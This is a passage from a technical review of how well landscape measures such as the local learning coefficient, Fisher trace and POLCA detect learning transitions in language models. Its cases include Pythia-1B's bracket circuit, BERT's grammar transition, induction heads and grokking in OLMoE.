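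| Measure | Own ablation effect | Median ablation curve | Own effect, 26 circuit components | Own effect, 118 others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Count of constrained directions | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| Gain curvature | 0.97 | 0.12 | 0.80 | 0.98 |

(For the count and the gain curvature, the correlations also exclude anything that the trace could predict.)

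Some of the trace's agreement is specific to the component. When a trace was paired with the ablation curve of another component chosen at random, the agreement was only 0.26, and 82% of traces matched their own component's curve better than they typically matched the others. Still, the 144 traces were mostly variations on one curve. The median rank correlation over training between two components' traces was 0.91, compared with 0.47 between their ablation effects.

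An experiment with hybrid models helps explain this. Ji and colleagues combined some layers from one checkpoint with the rest from a later one, so they could divide each change in a component's trace among its possible sources. The component's own weights accounted for only 21% of the change. Layers after it, which determine how strongly its output affects the prediction, accounted for 44%, and layers before it, which supply its input, accounted for 35%. A component's trace can therefore jump even when its own weights have not changed.

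The count has the opposite fault. It is specific to its component, but its correlation with the growing importance of the circuit's own components was only 0.09. Ji and colleagues explain this by the difference between the third and fourth rows of the curvature table. In their account, a circuit component becomes more important as its effect grows along directions that are already constrained, so the trace rises but the count does not change. If they are right, an alarm based on the count would tend to miss the kind of growth that a developer most wants to detect.

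The gain curvature measures how the predictions respond to scaling a component's output up or down slightly. It followed the ablation effect almost perfectly, which is not very surprising because ablation turns the same output down completely. When the analysis included gain curvature, the correlation between the trace and the ablation effect dropped to 0.07. If the task is already chosen, it would therefore be simpler to turn each component's output down slightly and watch the predictions than to measure the landscape around its parameters.

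### Eight heads that cover for one another

The eight heads of layer 1 show what any component-by-component measure can miss. For much of training, one could remove any of them with little effect, because the others did the same job. Removing all eight together did serious damage, as measured by the drop in contrast:

| Training step | All eight removed together | Sum of the eight drops when removed singly |
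|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 1.38 | −0.08 |
| 32,000 | 2.80 | 0.08 |
| 64,000 | 2.79 | 0.70 |
| 143,000 | 1.56 | 1.33 |

The sum of the eight Fisher traces clearly did not follow the joint effect. Between neighbouring checkpoints, changes in the two had a correlation of 0.03, with the effect measured by contrast. The correlation with the summed single effects was 0.71, but this used KL divergence instead. Measured by contrast, it was 0.22, with an uncertainty range that overlaps the one for the joint effect. Whether the summed traces followed the importance of the individual heads much better than that of the group therefore depends on how one measures importance.

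The table also shows that the heads reorganised substantially. At step 32,000 they were almost fully redundant, and by the end of training most of their joint contribution had become separate contributions. Comparing the intact model's performance at these two checkpoints would not have revealed the change, because its contrast was practically the same, 3.55 and 3.54. But the change took up much of the last 111,000 steps, which are more than three quarters of the run, so it was too slow to count as a transition.

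Ji and colleagues also studied 43 pairs of circuit components, testing whether a landscape measure of interaction correlated with the extra effect of removing both components. The median correlation was 0.14 to 0.16 on three new sets of strings, compared with about 0.05 for control pairs. The landscape measure does reflect interaction between components, but only weakly, and testing every pair among 144 components would require more than 10,000 comparisons.

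### Why the usual sampler leaves the neighbourhood

These measurements do not use SGLD, the noisy sampling method used for most published LLC estimates, because Ji and colleagues found that it moved the parameters too far. They counted a change as small only if it shifted the predictions by at most 0.02 nats of KL divergence, the loss by at most 0.1 nats and accuracy by at most two percentage points, and moved no weight matrix by more than half its typical weight size.

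They ran SGLD on five components and on the whole model at four checkpoints, with two walks each, using the standard software library's settings. All 48 walks ended outside the limits. After 160 steps at the smaller of two step sizes, the weights had moved by about three times their typical size, and the predictions had shifted by a median of 1.56 nats, nearly 80 times the limit.

The main cause is the random change that each step adds to every weight, typically of size √η, where η is the step size. These changes are independent and partly cancel, so after t steps the typical displacement is √(ηt). With η = 0.00001 and t = 160, this is 0.04, which is large for a weight in this model. The pull back to the starting point was too weak to matter over so few steps.

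The gradient caused a different error. It was small compared with the noise at each step, but it always pushed toward better predictions on the bracket strings, so the walk trained the model on the task. In at least 21 of the 24 cases, the average loss fell below the checkpoint's, which makes the estimated LLC negative. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) lists this failure among the problems to avoid when choosing settings. It tends to happen when the pull toward the checkpoint is weak, the inverse temperature is high and the step size is small.

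A stronger pull does not solve the problem. Ji and colleagues calculate that keeping the weights within a twentieth of their typical size would require a pull about 7,000 times stronger than in the library's settings. The samples would then reflect the pull and the noise, with almost no influence from the loss. They therefore impose the limits directly and discard samples that fall outside.

### What this means for the earlier Pythia estimates

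The test does not apply directly to the whole-model curves for Pythia because Urdshals and colleagues used the adaptive version of SGLD instead of the plain one, and a pull three times stronger than the library's. *From Global to Local* (2025) compared the two versions on the LLCs of individual attention heads. The adaptive version gave more consistent curves across step sizes. It returned invalid numbers when the step size was too large, whereas plain SGLD could return a plausible but wrong estimate.

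Still, the size of the published estimates suggests that those walks also went far beyond the limits. An estimate of 100 corresponds to an average rise in loss of 3.3 nats, 33 times the rise that Ji and colleagues allow. Urdshals and colleagues measured loss on ordinary text instead of brackets, but that is unlikely to account for such a large difference.

One possible defence is that a wide walk measures something real at a coarser scale. Urdshals and colleagues cite a proof by Chen and Murfet that the temperature acts as a resolution setting for the loss landscape. A high temperature would then blur fine detail without making the measurement meaningless. On this view, the limits Ji and colleagues chose correspond to one reasonable resolution among several.

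Their own data partly support this defence. Ji and colleagues also ran plain SGLD on every component at every checkpoint, with walks that went well outside the limits. They compared the resulting estimates with how accurately the distance back to the latest open bracket could be read from the model's internal state. Over the whole of training, the estimates from these wide walks had a median partial correlation of 0.46 with this accuracy, higher than any of the local measures. For changes between neighbouring checkpoints, however, the correlation was 0.02. The wide walks captured the slow trend but gave almost no information about when the steps occurred, which a method for detecting transitions needs to identify.

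### Early formation, few checkpoints and no boundaries

Ji and colleagues report no stage boundaries and did not apply a boundary rule like that of Hoogland and colleagues. They describe the model as acquiring the bracket skill gradually and only in part. Among the landscape measures, the Fisher trace of every component fell early in training, by a median factor of 9.4, and rose again late. The quartic correction, relative to the trace, peaked between steps 128 and 512 and then declined, with much the same shape in every component. This peak is perhaps the closest the curves come to a landmark, but nobody has shown that it coincides with a particular change in what the model can do.

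Even these shapes depend partly on the units. The main analysis measures every parameter change relative to the size of the weights at the end of training. In those units, the Fisher trace of one layer-8 head fell from 0.045 at the start to 0.023 at step 8,000, then climbed to 0.050. Measured relative to the size of the weights at each checkpoint, it rose throughout the six checkpoints listed, from 0.002 to 0.050. A true LLC would not depend on this choice. Anyone looking for a turning point in the Fisher trace would first have to show that the units did not produce it.

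One component of the skill could still change suddenly while the skill itself improved gradually. In the main task, a linear readout of the distance to the latest open bracket accounted for 23% of the variation in that distance at the start of training, 64% at step 2,000 and 59% at the end, so all the net improvement came in the first 1.4% of training. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) found similarly early changes in three models of about the same size, Pythia-1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. Their induction heads and previous-token heads passed a selectivity threshold within the first 0.3% to 2.1% of training.

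The correlations provide little information about this period. Pythia has only 12 checkpoints before step 2,000. Ji and colleagues used six checkpoints, including those at steps 512 and 2,000, to choose their settings, and rightly excluded them from the statistics. This leaves only one checkpoint between steps 256 and 3,000, so the correlation of 0.51 mostly describes the long period after the bracket information had formed. A sharp transition in that early window could have happened without affecting the correlation.

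Using these measures as an alarm also poses a more practical problem. Ji and colleagues computed them on bracket strings, so they had to know which skill they wanted to follow. In principle, one could repeat the procedure on many kinds of text and plot separate curves for each, but a developer who wants warning of an unexpected capability wouldn't know which kinds to choose.

### How far the result extends

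All of these results come from one training run of Pythia-1B, and another run might behave differently. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) left this model out of a comparison of Pythia sizes partly because it was the only one trained in the bfloat16 number format, which was chosen after the loss rose suddenly late in a half-precision run. Nobody has measured whether the number format affects the landscape. Repeating the measurements for 33 components on new bracket strings gave nearly identical curves, so the results don't depend on the particular strings used.

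A larger doubt is whether the agreement holds outside the synthetic task. At the final checkpoint, Ji and colleagues ranked all 144 components by estimated LLC and by ablation effect. The rank correlation was 0.64 on synthetic strings but 0.16 on brackets in natural text. For attention heads alone, the correlation on natural text was −0.18. They note that they had not identified the circuit on natural text, but this can't explain the lower correlation, because the comparison covers every component, whether or not it belongs to the circuit.

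The natural sample had only 177 closing brackets, compared with 5,493 in the synthetic one, so the lower figure is less certain. When Ji and colleagues changed all parameters by the same absolute amount, instead of in proportion to typical weight size, the correlations rose to 0.86 on synthetic strings and 0.56 on natural text. The ranking of components by their landscape therefore depends heavily on how the changes are scaled, and the theory gives no rule for choosing the scale. The stack directions mattered in both settings. Deleting them lowered accuracy on natural text from 83.6% to 58.2%, so the model uses them when it reads ordinary text and code.

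## Grammar in BERT and induction heads: sharp transitions seen in behaviour

Ji and colleagues' correlations for Pythia-1B used only one checkpoint between steps 256 and 3,000, a range that includes one of the two best-known sharp transitions in language models, the formation of induction heads. The other is when BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, begins to handle grammar. Researchers found both by tracking attention patterns and test scores, without the LLC. Both are therefore a fair benchmark for landscape measures, since a measure that misses changes this large is unlikely to find smaller ones.

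### The order of events in BERT

The standard version of BERT has about 110 million parameters. It learns by masked language modelling, in which it predicts a hidden 15% of the tokens in a text from the words on both sides.

By 2019 researchers had noticed that some attention heads in a fully trained BERT specialise in one grammatical relation, such as the link between a verb and its object. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, asked when this pattern forms and whether the model's grammar depends on it. They trained BERT from three random seeds and followed two scores:

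- The attention score is the share of words for which the model's attention picks out the right grammatical partner. For each type of relation, they used whichever head tracked it best, and checked the results against 1,000 newspaper articles with grammatical labels.
- The grammar score comes from BLiMP, a benchmark with 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. One pair is "These patients do respect themselves" and the same sentence ending in "himself". The model is right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%.

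The loss fell steeply between about step 20,000 and step 30,000 (2.6 to 3.9 billion tokens). The attention score jumped as this drop began, then leveled off while the loss kept falling. The grammar score jumped in the second part of the drop. All three seeds followed this order.

To date each jump, Chen and colleagues looked for the step t at which the slope of a curve f increases most, the one that maximises

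[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

where Δ is a fixed number of steps. Every curve has such a point, even a smooth one, so this rule can date a transition but can't show that there is one. The evidence for sharpness comes from the curves themselves and from two checks. Chen and colleagues replaced the right-or-wrong scores with continuous ones, because gradual improvement can look sudden when a model gets credit only for crossing a threshold. They also plotted the curves against how far the parameters had moved instead of the number of steps, in case the optimiser had simply sped up. The jumps remained both times. They do concede that a different architecture or better optimiser settings might remove them.

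### Suppressing the attention pattern

The order of the two jumps doesn't show that the second depends on the first. Comparing training runs doesn't show this either, since the attention score and the grammar score were uncorrelated across 25 public BERT models trained from different seeds.

Chen and colleagues therefore added a penalty to the training loss that discouraged this attention pattern from forming. The penalty was proportional to the strongest attention between grammatically related words. In other runs, they rewarded the pattern or removed the penalty early.

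| Training | Loss, step 100,000 | Grammar score | Loss, step 300,000 | Grammar score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.77 | 74% | 1.55 | 75% |
| Pattern suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 1.76 | 62% |
| Pattern suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% | 1.55 | 76% |
| Pattern rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 2.17 | 77% |

When the pattern was suppressed throughout training, neither score clearly jumped. This is good evidence that the grammar transition depends on the attention pattern or something closely tied to it, although the scores at step 300,000 have standard errors of up to five points. A stronger pattern did not reliably improve grammar, and rewarding the pattern raised the loss even more than suppressing it did.

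It is less certain whether these heads themselves produce the model's grammatical behaviour. *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* (2026) tested this by disrupting heads that attend from verbs to their subjects. This affected grammatical predictions more than disrupting random heads did, but on only one of two measures. Other parts of the model evidently carry grammatical information too. Researchers can still use the attention pattern to date the transition, even if the pattern is only part of what the model acquires.

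The suppressed model also learned in a different order. Its loss began a separate drop at around step 6,000, much earlier than in normal training, and then declined gradually. To find out what it was learning, Chen and colleagues hid one word in text fragments of various lengths and measured how well the model predicted it. In normal training, predictions improved at every length at once, around the time the attention pattern formed. The suppressed model's predictions improved in separate jumps, first for the longest fragments and later for shorter ones, while its overall loss looked smooth.

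Chen and colleagues saved fewer checkpoints around step 20,000 than around step 6,000, and they point out that this alone could make separate jumps look simultaneous. The attention pattern may therefore not fuse many small transitions into a single large one. The grammar transition in BERT may itself be a series of smaller ones that nobody has told apart.

Models came out worst on every measure when Chen and colleagues lifted the penalty in the middle of the early loss drop, and did better when they lifted it before or after. An alarm for such transitions could therefore help developers avoid changing the training settings at a bad time.

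### Which complexity measures moved

Chen and colleagues tracked three measures of complexity through the transition in normal training.

| Measure | How it is computed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic dimension | From distances between the vectors that represent different texts | Fell steeply before the attention jump, rose until the grammar jump, then declined |
| Squared gradient | Squared length of the gradient of the loss | Rose sharply as the attention pattern formed, until the grammar jump, then slowly declined |
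| Weight norm | Overall size of the classifier's weights | Rose throughout, and faster from the grammar jump onward |

The timing matches well, but only the squared gradient is a landscape measure, and its peak largely reflects the drop in the loss. Under plain gradient descent with small steps, each step lowers the loss by about the step size times the squared gradient, so a steep drop requires a large gradient. BERT's optimiser rescales the gradient, which weakens this relation but does not remove it.

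Chen and colleagues did not estimate the LLC. An estimate would be useful because the suppressed runs provide a control. If the LLC follows the grammar transition, it should change between steps 20,000 and 30,000 in normal training and show no such change when the penalty is on.

A transition over training steps also differs from the one in the Bayesian theory, where increasing the amount of data changes which of two solutions is favoured. *Attention Head Specialization* (2026) studies the Bayesian kind by training small BERT models separately on datasets of different fixed sizes and testing whether the grammatical heads appear at a critical amount of data.

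### Induction heads and the bump in the loss

Olsson and colleagues (2022), at Anthropic, studied how induction heads form in models that predict the next token. The same kind of head formed in Hoogland and colleagues' small transformer. At each position, a previous-token head in an earlier layer records which token came just before. An induction head in a later layer uses these records to find what followed the current token the last time it appeared.

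Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers, the largest with about 13 billion parameters. They measured the gain from context by comparing the loss at the 500th and 50th tokens, a method Hoogland and colleagues later borrowed. According to Kendiukhov's *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025), this gain rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 nats in every model with more than one layer, at around 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss curve showed a small bump.

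Olsson and colleagues also tested whether the circuit caused the improvement. They changed the architecture so that each position automatically received information about the previous token, which made the previous-token head unnecessary. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that one-layer models then gained an ability to use context that they otherwise never develop, and that the transition came earlier in deeper models.

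The evidence that induction heads help models use context is weaker for larger models. Olsson and colleagues showed by intervention that these heads produce much of the gain from context in small attention-only models. For the largest models they had only correlations, mainly that the heads and the gain appear at about the same time. Other heads could form during the same period and account for part of the gain.

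### When induction heads form in open models

The token window from 2022 depends on the training setup. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, compared 35 models. They trained 29 of these themselves, with 50 to 350 million parameters, and the other six were Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion. They gave each checkpoint a random sequence of tokens twice in a row and recorded how strongly its best head attended to the correct token in the first copy. They then fitted three connected straight lines to the resulting curve and took the first corner as the onset. This fit assumes a flat stretch, a rise and a plateau, so it has the same weakness as the rule for BERT.

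The number of training steps before onset followed a simple formula:

steps ≈ e^13.26 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62)

where B is the number of sequences in a batch and C is their length in tokens. It predicted the onset, counted in tokens, with a correlation of 0.986. With sequences of 1,024 tokens, for example, onset came after about 3,200 steps for batches of 16 and about 810 steps for batches of 512. In tokens the order reverses, with about 53 million for the small batches and 430 million for the large ones. So neither steps nor tokens alone carry over from one training run to another.

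The formula gives an onset at around step 400 for Pythia's batches. The LLC curves of Urdshals and colleagues start at step 2,000, so they cannot show how the LLC behaves at the onset.

Model size made no detectable difference to the timing across the six Pythia models, which all use the same batch size and sequence length. A modest effect would be hard to see, though, because each saved checkpoint in this period comes at about twice the step number of the one before. The formula omits other factors that matter. It gives about step 1,500 for the 3-million-parameter transformer of Hoogland and colleagues, but that model's induction heads formed after step 8,500, perhaps partly because it has a small vocabulary and no MLP layers.

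### How sharp the change is

How sharply induction heads form depends partly on the training data. Aoyama and colleagues found that the heads formed more slowly when training texts were shorter, and never formed with sequences of 16 tokens or fewer. The heads also strengthened more slowly when fewer texts contained repeated pairs of tokens, but this had no significant effect on when they began to strengthen. A model may therefore not show as sharp a transition as another model of the same architecture trained on different data.

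*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) examined seven Pythia models at eight training checkpoints. Induction heads strengthened abruptly near step 1,000, then leveled off or declined slightly. Function-vector heads, which represent the task that a set of examples demonstrates, appeared around step 16,000 and strengthened gradually until the end of training. Few-shot accuracy began to improve at about the same time as the induction heads appeared, but, like the function-vector heads, it rose gradually until the end of training.

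Eight checkpoints are too few to show how abrupt the early rise is, and *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* has a similar limitation. In Pythia-1B, the strongest induction head's attention to the correct token was 3.9 times a baseline at 1.1 billion training tokens and 172 times at 6.3 billion, with no measurement in between. For the two OLMo-family models in the study, the earliest public checkpoints come at 2 billion and 20 billion tokens, probably after induction heads had started to form.

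A model's behaviour can improve sharply without a sharp change in any one part. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in a controlled setting where many heads gradually became induction heads and their contributions added up to a sudden improvement. An LLC for a single head might then change gradually even when the whole model changes abruptly.

The attention heads behind a behaviour can also change after the behaviour has settled. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* compared the first heads to pass its induction test with the final set, and found that only about a third of the heads in either set were in both. In OLMoE, the two strongest early induction heads had almost completely stopped showing the induction pattern by the end of training. A developer who tracked only the model's ability to copy patterns would see little of this change.

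The same study describes a later candidate for a sharp transition, involving attention sinks, which are heads that send much of their attention to the first token of a text, whatever that token is. In OLMo 1B, the share of these heads rose from 7% to 70% between two of the study's checkpoints, while in Pythia-1B and OLMoE it grew gradually. But the two OLMo checkpoints are 147 billion tokens apart, about half of Pythia's entire training run, so a steady rise between them would look just as abrupt.

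### Why these cases say little about later training

In both cases, researchers knew what to look for because they had described grammatical heads in finished BERT models, and induction heads in small transformers, before tracing either through training. Barez and colleagues point out that nearly all claims of early warning from a model's internals likewise come from studying the finished mechanism first and then looking for it in older checkpoints. BERT's transition was clearly visible in the loss curve, so monitoring the loss alone would have detected it. Detecting it with a landscape measure shows only that the measure can match the loss curve. The induction bump is a harder test because it is so small.

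The two transitions may not be independent examples. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) treats them as a single early transition in which attention heads specialise. If that is right, they are one well-documented period of reorganisation, observed in two kinds of model, rather than two stages in a long series.

That period is also very early in training. BERT's transition ended 3% of the way through its planned million steps, and induction heads begin to form in the first 0.3% of Pythia's training. At this point the loss is falling fast and the model is learning patterns that occur in almost every text. Skills that are needed less often may come later and affect far fewer tokens, so even a sudden gain in one could leave the average loss almost unchanged. The clearest evidence in this section about later training comes from the function-vector heads, which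 developed over more than 120,000 steps with no sharp transition.

Chen and colleagues analysed BERT only up to step 300,000 because longer runs often became unstable. Restarting those runs or changing their number format produced artificial transitions, which an alarm would have to distinguish from changes in what the model had learned.

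## Many small breakthroughs beneath a smooth loss curve

A smooth loss curve could hide many sudden gains in rarely needed skills. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) argue that such hidden breakthroughs are frequent. Their method, POLCA (projection-oriented loss change allocation), splits every change in the loss by example and by the direction in which the parameters moved.

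Splitting the loss by example alone would not be enough, because predicting one token can take several skills. If the model learns them at different times, the token's loss falls several times, and no single group of tokens shares its whole curve. Kangaslahti and colleagues assume that each skill depends on movement in its own direction in parameter space. A separate curve for each direction should then distinguish the skills.

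### How POLCA works

1. Choose the directions. At a series of checkpoints, find the direction in which the average loss curves most strongly, looking only at right angles to the directions already chosen. Add it to the list.
2. Divide up the loss. Between two neighbouring measurements, work out how much of each example's change in loss came from movement along each direction.
3. Add up these changes over training. This gives one curve, the projected loss, for each pair of example and direction.
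4. Drop the directions along which the average projected loss rose over training, since these probably reflect the parameters bouncing back and forth. For each remaining direction, drop the tokens whose own projected loss rose.
5. Group the remaining curves by shape, one direction at a time, with a standard clustering algorithm that also sets outliers aside.

The second step uses the approximation

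change in loss ≈ slope × movement + ½ × curvature × movement²

where all three quantities refer to one direction, and the slope and curvature are those of the example's own loss. Suppose an example's loss has a slope of 0.5 and a curvature of 10 along some direction, and the parameters move by −0.02. The first term is −0.01 and the second is +0.002, so POLCA credits this direction with lowering the example's loss by 0.008 nats. Computing the curvature separately for every example would take too long, so Kangaslahti and colleagues estimate it from the average curvature and from how much the example's slope changed. This second term turns out to make little difference to the results.

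The approximation covers only the chosen directions, so the curves leave out whatever the model learned by moving in any other direction. The first experiment used 50 directions in a space of about 9.5 million dimensions.

### Carrying in three-digit addition

Kangaslahti and colleagues first trained a three-layer transformer with 9 million parameters to add two three-digit numbers. In 385 + 247 = 632, the tens digit and the hundreds digit each need a 1 carried over from the column to their right, while the units digit does not. They tested whether POLCA would separate the digits that need a carry from those that don't, without being given any information about carrying.

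Training took 10,000 steps, and the researchers added one direction every 200 steps. They followed 5,000 output digits from 1,250 sums. For each way of making the curves, they report the homogeneity of the best cluster, which is the share of its digits that need a carry. They also report the share of clusters with a hidden breakthrough, which is one after step 1,000, when the average loss flattens.

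| Curves that went into the clustering | Best carry cluster | Clusters with a hidden breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss of each digit | 0.514 | 0% |
| Loss change credited to 50 single parameters | 0.792 | 1.9% |
| Squared slope along POLCA's directions | 0.664 | 28.4% |
| POLCA with random directions | 0.902 | 3.1% |
| POLCA with the checkpoints in shuffled order | 0.856 | 30.4% |
| POLCA | 0.973 | 35.5% |

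Clustering the ordinary loss curves separated the digits by position, since the model learns the four positions at different times, but it did not isolate carrying. If the input digits are random, about 45% of tens digits and 50% of hundreds digits need a carry, so a cluster in which 51% need one is hardly better than a random sample of those digits. Almost all the digits in POLCA's best cluster need a carry, and the cluster contains 74% of the carry digits that the algorithm did not set aside as outliers.

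The comparison favours POLCA somewhat, because the table gives the best cluster from each method and POLCA had more to choose from. It produces a new set of clusters for every direction, while the ordinary loss curves produced only two clusters. Kangaslahti and colleagues also tuned the clustering settings for the best performance on this task. Luck is still an unlikely explanation, since POLCA's second and third best clusters reached 0.946 and 0.903.

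Random directions produced a carry cluster with a homogeneity of 0.902, although hardly any of their clusters had a hidden breakthrough. Digits that need a carry evidently share a recognisable history along almost any direction, so a method can pick them out without finding a late, sudden change. The 0.973 is therefore good evidence that POLCA sorts examples by skill, but not much evidence about whether the model learned carrying in a breakthrough. Evidence for a breakthrough has to come from the right-hand column.

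### Grammatical patterns in a model trained on Wikipedia

The second model had 40 million parameters and trained for 14,000 steps on about 115 million tokens of English Wikipedia. Kangaslahti and colleagues followed 12,600 tokens along 30 directions. They dropped four directions because the average projected loss rose along them. Of the other 26 directions, 22 had at least one cluster with a simple grammatical label.

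To find these labels, a program tagged each token and the three before it with their parts of speech. A label counted as simple if one or two parts of speech covered at least 70% of the cluster at one of these four positions. The researchers then refined the labels by hand, using the ten examples nearest the centre of each cluster. One cluster contained words such as "from" after the first clause of a sentence, another contained commas after a parenthetical phrase, and a third contained appositives, which are noun phrases that rename the noun before them.

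For some clusters, the loss rose while it fell for others. Along one direction, the projected loss for appositives moved opposite to that for similar phrases that were not appositives, such as items in a list. Movement that helped the model with one construction made it worse at the other for a while, although it generally helped more than it hurt. Such changes partly cancel out in an average over all tokens, which is another reason the total loss can look smoother than its parts.

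The figure of 22 out of 26 counts directions with a cluster that someone can describe, whether or not anything sudden happened in it. It doesn't count distinct skills, since clusters of repeated line breaks, for example, appear along at least two directions. For the Wikipedia model, Kangaslahti and colleagues don't report what share of clusters had hidden breakthroughs. They show curves for selected directions and describe some of them as having apparent breakthroughs, so the only count of breakthroughs comes from the addition task.

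### What counts as a breakthrough

Kangaslahti and colleagues date a breakthrough to the point where a curve's slope increases most, a rule Chen and colleagues used for BERT. The rule has no minimum size for the change, so it would also assign a breakthrough date to a slight bend or a curve of pure noise.

Taken literally, the published formula finds the end of a breakthrough when applied to a loss, though the paper calls it the start. The formula marks the point where the slope increases most. BERT's scores rose as the model improved, so this point came at the start of a jump. A loss falls instead, and its slope becomes more negative as a drop begins, then returns towards zero, so it increases most where the drop ends. The code may reverse the sign. If it doesn't, some of the "hidden" breakthroughs may have begun while the average loss was still falling.

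A cluster counts as having a hidden breakthrough if the sharpest bends in its members' curves come, on average, after step 1,000. Even bends scattered at random over the 10,000 steps would meet this test, because their average would be about step 5,000. The count of zero for ordinary loss curves is also less informative than it looks. The researchers chose step 1,000 because the average loss flattens there, so most ordinary curves were bound to have their sharpest bend earlier.

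The fourth step of the method keeps only the tokens whose projected loss ends lower than it began. This removes 47% of the tokens for each direction in the addition task and 53% in the Wikipedia model. Kangaslahti and colleagues take this to mean that any one direction is irrelevant to learning many of the examples. But the step would also remove about half the tokens if the projected losses drifted up and down at random. Because of this filter, the downward trend in the remaining curves is not in itself a sign of learning.

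### Controls that would separate breakthroughs from noise

Shuffling the curves would be a direct test. For each token separately, one could put the changes in projected loss after step 1,000 in a random order and add them up again. The new curves would contain the same ups and downs, but tokens would no longer change together. If clusters of shuffled curves had hidden breakthroughs nearly as often as clusters of real ones, the 35.5% would mean very little. Another test would be to retrain the model from other random seeds and check whether the same tokens change suddenly at about the same step. Kangaslahti and colleagues report neither test.

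Their nearest substitute is the set of random directions, where only 3.1% of clusters had a hidden breakthrough, so the rule doesn't flag everything. But high-curvature directions also differ from random ones because parameters tend to oscillate along them, as Kangaslahti and colleagues point out, and this could produce late bends too. About nine tenths of POLCA's directions come from checkpoints after step 1,000, which may also favour late changes. The squared slope along the same directions doesn't measure a change in loss, yet 28.4% of its clusters had a hidden breakthrough. The researchers suspect that the choice of directions accounts for most of the difference between methods.

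Repeated training runs lend some support to the general idea. *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (Chang and Tu, 2023) compared five runs on a million tokens that the models had not trained on. The loss on individual tokens often rose or fell suddenly, and these changes were surprisingly consistent across runs, so noise peculiar to one run can't explain them. But the study measured ordinary loss on single tokens, so it doesn't validate POLCA's directions. The sudden changes also include increases in loss, where a model gets worse at predicting a token it had predicted well.

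In the Quanta Magazine interview *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, Saphra says that companies rarely release checkpoints from the middle of training, and that access to more than one run of a large model is even rarer. She also complains that much research ignores random variation between runs.

### Limits on larger models

Kangaslahti and colleagues name two obstacles to using POLCA on larger models, one of which is the computation needed to find high-curvature directions. They think directions that are easier to compute might work, since random directions identified arithmetic carrying almost as well. However, random directions also revealed almost no hidden breakthroughs.

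The other obstacle is the small number of checkpoints. The POLCA paper measured the addition model every 20 steps and the Wikipedia model every 200, and it predicts a weaker signal when measurements are further apart. For the Wikipedia model, 200 steps cover about 1.6 million tokens. Pythia's later checkpoints are about 2.1 billion tokens apart, more than a thousand times as much text. POLCA's formula also assumes that the parameters move only a short way between measurements, which is unlikely to be true over such a gap.

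POLCA in its present form could not serve as an alarm during training either, because it works only on a finished run. It chooses directions using checkpoints from throughout training, drops tokens based on how their curves end, and clusters whole curves.

### Data groups that switch at different times in OLMoE

For models of more practical size, the main evidence comes from research on grokking, in which a network generalises long after it has memorised its training data. In the classic experiments, a small network trains repeatedly on the same few thousand examples. But a large language model trains on most of its text only once, so it is not obvious what grokking would mean for such a model.

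Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for it in OLMoE, a model with 7 billion parameters. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model: each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. The researchers compared ten evenly spaced checkpoints in four areas, namely math, code, commonsense questions and chemistry:

1. They drew 10,000 training texts for each area. A text counted as memorized from the first checkpoint after which its loss stayed below a threshold and within 0.05 nats of its final value.
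2. They gave each checkpoint a short course of extra training so that it could follow instructions, and then tested it on benchmark questions.
3. They grouped the texts by the step at which the model memorized them, and the questions by the step after which the model answered them correctly almost every time.
4. They paired each group of texts with a group of questions on similar subjects.

The model memorized different groups of text at different steps, and its answers to the matching questions improved later still. In the four math pairs that Li and colleagues show, groups memorized later also had longer delays before this improvement. Math and code scores began to rise steadily only after the model had memorized many more texts than it needed for commonsense and chemistry. The researchers describe many local transitions, each with its own timing, and conclude that there is no "global grokking",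 in which the whole model switches at once.

If that is correct, a 7-billion-parameter model would have no single moment of change for an alarm to detect. But the local transitions look sudden in large part because of how Li and colleagues formed the groups. A group that contains only the questions the model got right from step 600,000 onwards is certain to improve at about step 600,000. Likewise, a group of texts whose loss stayed near its final value after a given step is certain to show a flat curve from then on. Even if individual questions flipped at random times, grouping them by the time of the flip would produce the same pattern. The delays are more informative, but they are hard to interpret without knowing how long they are when texts and questions are paired at random, which Li and colleagues don't report.

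"Memorized" also overstates what the model has done. For chemistry, Li and colleagues tried thresholds from 1.5 to 2.0 nats, which correspond to a geometric mean probability of about 13% to 22% for the right token. They set the threshold in each area so that 20% to 25% of texts would qualify before the last checkpoint. The model reads most texts only once, so it may "memorize" a text before seeing it. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and say that earlier work might have called it generalisation. Their first event is perhaps better described as the point where the model stops improving at predicting a text.

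The extra training before each test also makes it unclear whether the gains come from pretraining alone, as Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*. A later checkpoint might just respond better to the tuning. The checkpoints are about 120,000 steps apart, so a rise from one to the next could have been gradual.

Li and colleagues also tracked which experts the router chose. After the loss on a group of texts had settled, texts from the same area took increasingly similar routes through the model. The routes of math and code texts did not become more similar to each other, so the change was not just a general drift in the router. Routes that keep changing after the loss has settled are a sign of the kind of hidden reorganization that POLCA is meant to find. But this reorganization looks gradual, and the researchers summarise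 it with smooth trend lines.

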